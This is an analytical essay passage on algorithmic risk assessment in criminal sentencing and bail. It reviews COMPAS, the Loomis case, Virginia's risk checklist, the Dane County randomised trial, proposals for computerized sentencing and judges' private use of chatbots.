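In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) tested whether untrained people could predict reoffending as well as COMPAS. They recruited 400 participants online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real Broward defendants, giving sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. Participants learned after each prediction whether they were right. On average, they were right 62 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for COMPAS, and their predictions were about as unequal between black and white defendants as those of COMPAS. A formula using only age and number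 of previous convictions also had almost the same accuracy as COMPAS.

equivant objected that the researchers had probably built and tested the two-factor formula on the same data, which makes a formula look better than it is. The company also took the similar accuracy as a compliment, since it agreed with other studies that had found COMPAS satisfactory. That answers the charge that COMPAS doesn't work, but it gives a court little reason to buy it.

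COMPAS compared better with people in a later study. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) first repeated the comparison with new participants and got nearly the same result, with people right 64 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65 per cent. They then tested predictions of violent reoffending, which only 11 per cent of the defendants in that dataset went on to commit. COMPAS was right 89 per cent of the time. Participants were right 83 per cent of the time when they learned the outcome after each case, but only 60 per cent when they did not, because they greatly overestimated the risk.

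Predicting that nobody will reoffend would be about as accurate as the 89 per cent figure, so a better test is how well people and tools identify the riskiest offenders. In one set of cases from another state, participants were given fuller descriptions but no feedback. The half of offenders they judged riskiest included 58 per cent of those who later returned to prison, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The half that the LSI-R, a rival of COMPAS, rated riskiest included 74 per cent.

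Lin and colleagues studied members of the public, not judges, but their finding about feedback is relevant to Markou's argument that courts learn from their mistakes. People's predictions improved when they learned the outcome immediately. Judges seldom get such immediate feedback, and may never learn what happened to the people they sentenced.

### Validation in Wisconsin and elsewhere

Studies of COMPAS elsewhere have had mixed results. The New York State Division of Criminal Justice Services, in its *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Needs Assessment Study*, found that the general scale had an AUC of 0.71 among people on probation, slightly above the 0.70 that Northpointe treats as satisfactory. Fass, Heilbrun and colleagues, in *The LSI-R and the Compas*, followed 975 men, many of them from ethnic minorities, for a year after their release from New Jersey prisons and found inconsistent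 results for both tools.

*Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 study, tests whether scores predict misconduct in custody at a New Mexico jail, so it has no direct bearing on sentencing. The researchers repeated the validation because the jail's population and the rules on pretrial detention had both changed since Northpointe's own validation there in 2020. Changes like these are a reason to repeat such work anywhere.

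The Loomis court told judges to note that no study had validated COMPAS on a Wisconsin population, and there still seems to be no such published study. The state did have new norm groups, however. According to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), the department had collected more than 250,000 assessments and would start comparing offenders with others from Wisconsin on 25 January 2016. The court's caution about a national sample was therefore already out of date for new assessments when the justices wrote it that July. But new norms do not test the scores against what offenders later did.

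The closest thing to a validation is a student thesis that uses the department's data, Loudermilk Bhatia's *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* (2024). It concludes that COMPAS is valid "on a general level" but calls for rigorous external validation. The state has commissioned such work before, in CSG Justice Center's *Validation of the Wisconsin Department of Corrections Risk Assessment Instrument*, which tested an earlier tool that nobody had validated since 1984.

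The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2023) records that the department switched to a revised COMPAS in August 2022, so any study of the version that scored Loomis would now be of limited use. The new version has no violence scale, and its general scale is a sum that staff can work out by hand. This makes it much closer to the reviewable tool that Markou wanted. The report's pages on COMPAS give the share of offenders in each risk band, but not the bands' reoffending rates or a breakdown by race, so nobody outside the department can tell whether the gap that ProPublica found in Florida also exists in Wisconsin.

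### Judges' own disparities

Markou never compares COMPAS with human judges, although a court that stops using it still has to sentence people. Human sentencing also has large disparities. The 2017 Lammy review, cited in the mathematics magazine Plus, found that in England and Wales the odds of a prison sentence for drug offences were around 240 per cent higher for ethnic minority offenders than for white ones. Some of that difference may reflect the cases themselves, but later research supports the view that unfair treatment accounts for part of it. Kleinberg and colleagues also say that their theorem applies to human decision-makers as much as to software. Judges who estimate risk will therefore face the same conflict between kinds of fairness, although there is no table of their error rates to show it.

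Markou's evidence shows that in one Florida county, wrong high-risk labels fell much more heavily on black defendants. Northpointe's reply explains much of that gap but doesn't lessen the harm to the people who were wrongly labelled. But the essay gives no reason to think that judges would make fewer such errors, or spread them more evenly, without the scores. This would be hard to measure, because imprisoning someone who seems dangerous removes most of the chance to find out whether the judge was wrong.

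## Whether judges hand over the decision

Markou asks what the point is of "offloading decision making (at least in part) to an algorithm" when the matter is uniquely human. The question combines two claims. The first is that a score sways a judge who remains formally in charge, which researchers can test. The second is that people should not leave punishment to software, however good it is. Whether they should depends on what punishment is for.

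### Judge Horne's two accounts

When Judge Horne ruled out probation, he told Loomis that his history, his record on supervision and the risk tools suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". When he later refused a new hearing, Horne said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" if the presentence report had never mentioned COMPAS. He explained that he had formed his view from the offences and Loomis's past, then turned to the tool, which supported it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that he had given the score "little or no weight".

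Both statements can be true, since a judge may mention a reason that did not affect the sentence. But the later one is poor evidence, because Horne was judging his own motives after the event while defending his sentence. Wisconsin law also required Loomis to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge had relied on an improper factor, and a defendant cannot show how a hearing without that factor would have ended. Loomis's lawyer didn't try to show this. He told the justices that he would not have challenged the sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS, and argued that judges should not consider the scores at all.

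Neither Markou nor the court points out that two of Horne's reasons overlapped. He treated Loomis's record on supervision as one reason and the risk tools as another, but COMPAS draws on that same record. The answers in its report covered Loomis's returns to custody and his four new charges or arrests while on probation. A score based partly on those answers will tend to match the view of a judge who has just read them, and the match can look like independent support.

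Markou's doubt about the "same sentence" claim is therefore fair, and nobody can settle it in Loomis's case. The Wisconsin ruling only requires judges to give other reasons that support the sentence, which they can do afterwards whatever their actual reasons were. In future cases, courts could get better evidence by having judges write down a provisional sentence before they see the score.

### Virginia's judges and the ticked box

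Virginia is a better test of whether judges hand over the decision. According to *Judging Risk*, it was the first state to build risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines so that the lowest-risk drug and property offenders could receive alternative sentences. The judge receives the tool as a worksheet with a checklist of points, so its effects have little to do with secrecy.

The checklist came into use statewide in July 2002. It applies to people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences for whom the guidelines recommend jail or prison. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while having been imprisoned five or more times as an adult adds only nine. If the total falls below a cutoff, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommends a lighter punishment, such as probation.

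Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. Defendants a point or two apart are much alike, but only those below the cutoff had the recommendation box ticked. They were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter, so the recommendation did influence sentences. But judges followed it in only 44 per cent of the cases where the box was ticked, and they seemed to use the scores less over time.

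The score was also weak. In their *Online Appendix* (2023), Stevenson and Doleac put its AUC at 0.58, not far above the 0.5 of a coin toss. They built a machine-learning version with much more data and reached only 0.59. They suspect the figures are low partly because the offenders the tool covers are so similar. Still, the score's weakness should worry anyone who assumes judges will discount a tool in proportion to its faults.

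Part of the effect may have come from the rules rather than from judges' trust in the score. Virginia judges must justify in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, and the ticked box brought lighter sentences within them, so a judge who already wanted to be lenient had less to explain. COMPAS didn't change what Horne had to justify in this way, so we can't use the Virginia figures to estimate how much it influenced the sentence he imposed.

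Stevenson and Doleac estimated the tool's overall effect by comparing sentences before and after it was introduced, using offenders it did not cover as a control group. Jail and prison time shifted from people with low scores to people with high ones, but the total did not fall, and they found no sign of less reoffending. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again report no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

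Virginia also had a tool for sex offenders, which the state designed only to permit longer sentences. After its introduction, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences fell by about 24 per cent. Several judges told the researchers that a low score gave them something to point to if a person they had treated leniently committed another crime. This explanation rests mostly on interviews. If it is right, these judges still made the decision themselves, and were more willing to be lenient because they would not bear all the blame, whereas Markou fears that a score will make judges defer to it.

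The study can't fully separate judges' decisions from prosecutors' decisions. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and the lawyers negotiating a plea could already see the risk score. Slobogin (2024), who favours risk assessment, notes that in states with determinate sentencing, prosecutors in effect set the range through the charges they bring, and judges choose a point within it. A prosecutor who offers a worse deal because of a high score doesn't have to say so in open court. Markou's worry about hidden influence probably applies more strongly to these negotiations than to the sentencing hearing he describes.

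### A randomised trial in Dane County

The cleanest evidence comes from Wisconsin itself, though it concerns bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal record to estimate whether someone will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the scores into advice either to require cash bail or to release the person on a signature bond, a signed promise to return.

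A court employee numbered the cases in the order they came in, and the judge received the scores and the advice only for even-numbered cases. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The researchers first analysed 1,891 cases from its opening year and found little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what the arrested people did afterwards.

That average hides some influence. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a slightly updated version of the same data to check how often the judge and the tool agreed, case by case:

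| | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the tool | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| More lenient than the tool | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Harsher than the tool | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Signature bonds, all cases | 74.8% | 74.4% |

The judge gave signature bonds equally often in both halves of the trial, but when he saw the tool's advice, he agreed with it in about one more case out of every 18. As in Virginia, the tool seems to have changed who received the lighter treatment more than how many people received it.

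Whether those changes were improvements is harder to measure, because nobody knows what a person given cash bail would have done if released on a signature bond. Suppose that 70 in every 100 people would behave well if released, and the judge releases 55 of them. He has imposed cash bail needlessly on the other 15, but the researchers can't work out that number because they can count only the 55. They can still compare cases with and without advice. Because the advice was assigned at random, the unknown 70 should be about the same in both groups and cancels out. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the judge made mistakes with and without the advice. Following the tool automatically would have been worse, mainly because it would have meant cash bail for more people who would not have offended.

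The judge did not hand the decision over to the machine, but he did not make better decisions with its help either.

The trial has serious limits as evidence about sentencing. According to The Good Men Project, a single judge held all the hearings, so his habits may not be typical. He also saw the advice in half his cases, and may have applied what he learned from it to the rest. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses data from the trial to simulate judges who respond to the tool in different ways, and examines how much this would change the estimated effect. Since risk is only part of what a sentencing judge must weigh, a score ought to influence decisions less at sentencing than at bail, but this trial can't show whether it does.

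### Whether a good tool should punish

Markou gives two reasons for leaving punishment to humans, the use of juries and the human ability to learn from mistakes, but develops neither. The appeal to juries is weak even for Virginia. Juries did set sentences there at the time of Stevenson and Doleac's study, but jury trials produced only about 2 per cent of felony convictions. An argument from juries also counts at least as much against plea bargaining as against software.

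A better reason for judges to keep the decision is that a risk score counts youth only as a danger, while courts have long treated immaturity as a reason to blame someone less. Virginia's checklist marks people under 23 as risky because they reoffend more often. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had followed the tool completely, young defendants' chance of jail or prison would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones. The actual rise was 4 points, because judges kept making allowances for youth.

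When Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants with the same risk score, guideline sentence and judge, those under 23 received sentences about 23 per cent shorter than older defendants, and black defendants received sentences about 12 per cent longer than others. Judges used their discretion with young defendants to correct for something the tool could not measure, but they apparently also used it to treat people unequally by race.

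Markou later gave his argument about learning a firmer basis in *Is Law Computable?* (2020), a collection he edited with Simon Deakin. The two argue that legal reasoning depends on ordinary language, whose categories courts keep revising as new cases arise, and that calculation cannot fully reproduce this process. Applied to punishment, their argument means that what counts as a serious crime or a good excuse changes, partly because defendants and their lawyers argue about it. Software that copied past sentences would keep applying the old meanings until somebody rewrote it. This is a good objection to replacing judges, but a much weaker one to showing them an additional number.

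### The case for sentencing by computer

Bagaric and Wolf, who cite Markou's essay for the Roberts remark, want a computer to replace the judge's calculation, which is roughly what Markou fears. It would apply sentencing law by giving a set weight to each relevant fact about the offence and the offender, whereas COMPAS predicts crime.

They think sentencing suits a computer better than most judicial work. By that stage the court has settled the facts, so nobody needs to decide which witness to believe. In much of America, a grid already sets the penalty, mainly by the seriousness of the crime and the offender's record. Under the federal guidelines, for example, a crime at level 15 carries 18 to 24 months for a first offender and 41 to 51 months for someone in the highest criminal history category. A computer could apply the grid the same way every time. It could also leave out any factor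 that discriminates directly or indirectly against minorities, which is hard to guarantee with a judge.

Bagaric and Wolf also hope that computerized sentencing will lead to broader political change. The United States imprisons almost 700 people per 100,000, more than five times the average rate in other developed countries, and they put much of the blame on harsh fixed penalties. When sentencing moved to grids, people also rethought what sentences were for, and Bagaric and Wolf expect a move to computers to prompt another rethink, this time guided by evidence about what punishment achieves. They admit that a program might miss what an experienced judge knows and produce sentences too harsh or too soft, but they believe careful design can prevent this.

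They have a good answer to Markou's objection to a secret formula, because they propose a transparent one that would expose more of the reasoning than many judges do. Their political argument is much weaker. By their own account, legislators who wanted to look tough on crime wrote the severe grids, and the same legislators would have to approve the weights in the new program. A computer would apply a cruel rule as consistently as a fair one, with no judge to soften it. Judges already depart often from the federal grid, and in 2016 only 49 per cent of federal sentences fell within the guideline range.

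Thomsen goes further and argues that a well-designed system would come closer to the just sentence than human judges do. Testing this requires knowing what the just sentence is. If the test is agreement with past judges, the software can at best match them, including their disparities. A test based on reducing reoffending would ignore what offenders deserve, so the software could pass it by giving everyone a long enough sentence.

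Even experienced judges disagree about the aim of a sentence. English law gives them five purposes of sentencing and lets them decide how much weight each one gets. Plus describes the case of a man who seriously injured someone with a hammer. The Crown Court gave him a three-year community order with mental health treatment and supervision, and the Court of Appeal replaced it with five years in prison. The courts disagreed about what the sentence was meant to achieve, and greater accuracy could not have resolved that disagreement. Somebody has to choose the purpose before a computer can calculate anything, and Markou has more reason to call that choice human than any other part of punishment.

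Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, believes that even an accurate risk score should not lengthen a sentence, because the offender would be serving time for crimes he has not committed. The Wisconsin Supreme Court came close to agreeing when it called risk assessment "a poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence and quoted scholars who say that risk should never raise a sentence above what a person morally deserves.

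Better software could answer most of Markou's objections, but not Rakoff's. Rakoff's objection, however, applies equally to a judge who adds two years because a defendant strikes him as dangerous, which judges did long before COMPAS. Anyone who accepts it has to give up longer sentences for dangerousness, or at least cap them at what the crime deserves. Within such a cap, a score could still help courts find people who don't need to be in prison. Slobogin defends risk assessment partly on this ground, since prison can make low-risk offenders more likely to commit crimes.

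### How much use is hidden

Markou also warned that nobody knew how widely courts were using such systems. This was an exaggeration for American risk tools. The Loomis opinion cites laws in Kentucky, Ohio and Pennsylvania that provide for risk assessment at sentencing. By 2023, Stevenson and Doleac had listed 27 states that used it in some form, and six more where at least one county used or permitted it.

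However, the way they compiled the list gives his complaint some support. Much of it rests on statutes and court rules, but for Hawaii, Illinois and North Carolina they relied on a document from the company behind the LSI-R, and for eleven other states on a footnote in a 2014 law journal article. If two specialists had to work this way, a defendant would struggle to find out what his local court does. The list doesn't confirm the closed trials that Markou said he had heard about, but a closed trial would be unlikely to appear in it.

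The main uses elsewhere are also public. In England and Wales, probation officers assess offenders with a tool called OASys, and the results can reach the judge through a pre-sentence report. Malaysia came closer to what Markou feared in 2020, when courts in the states of Sabah and Sarawak began a publicly announced pilot of software that recommended sentences for drug possession and rape, although judges still made the final decision.

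Language models fit his warning better than any of these. A court has to buy COMPAS, train staff to use it and attach the result to a report, which leaves records. A judge alone in his office can put the facts of a case to a chatbot. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, first issued in December 2023, holds them personally responsible for anything they produce with AI, but does not generally require them to describe their preparatory work. A defendant may therefore not know that a chatbot was used, whereas Loomis knew there was a score he could dispute. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried a language model on the Dane County bail cases in 2024 and found that it decided them less accurately than the judge. Models have improved greatly since then, which makes private use more tempting.
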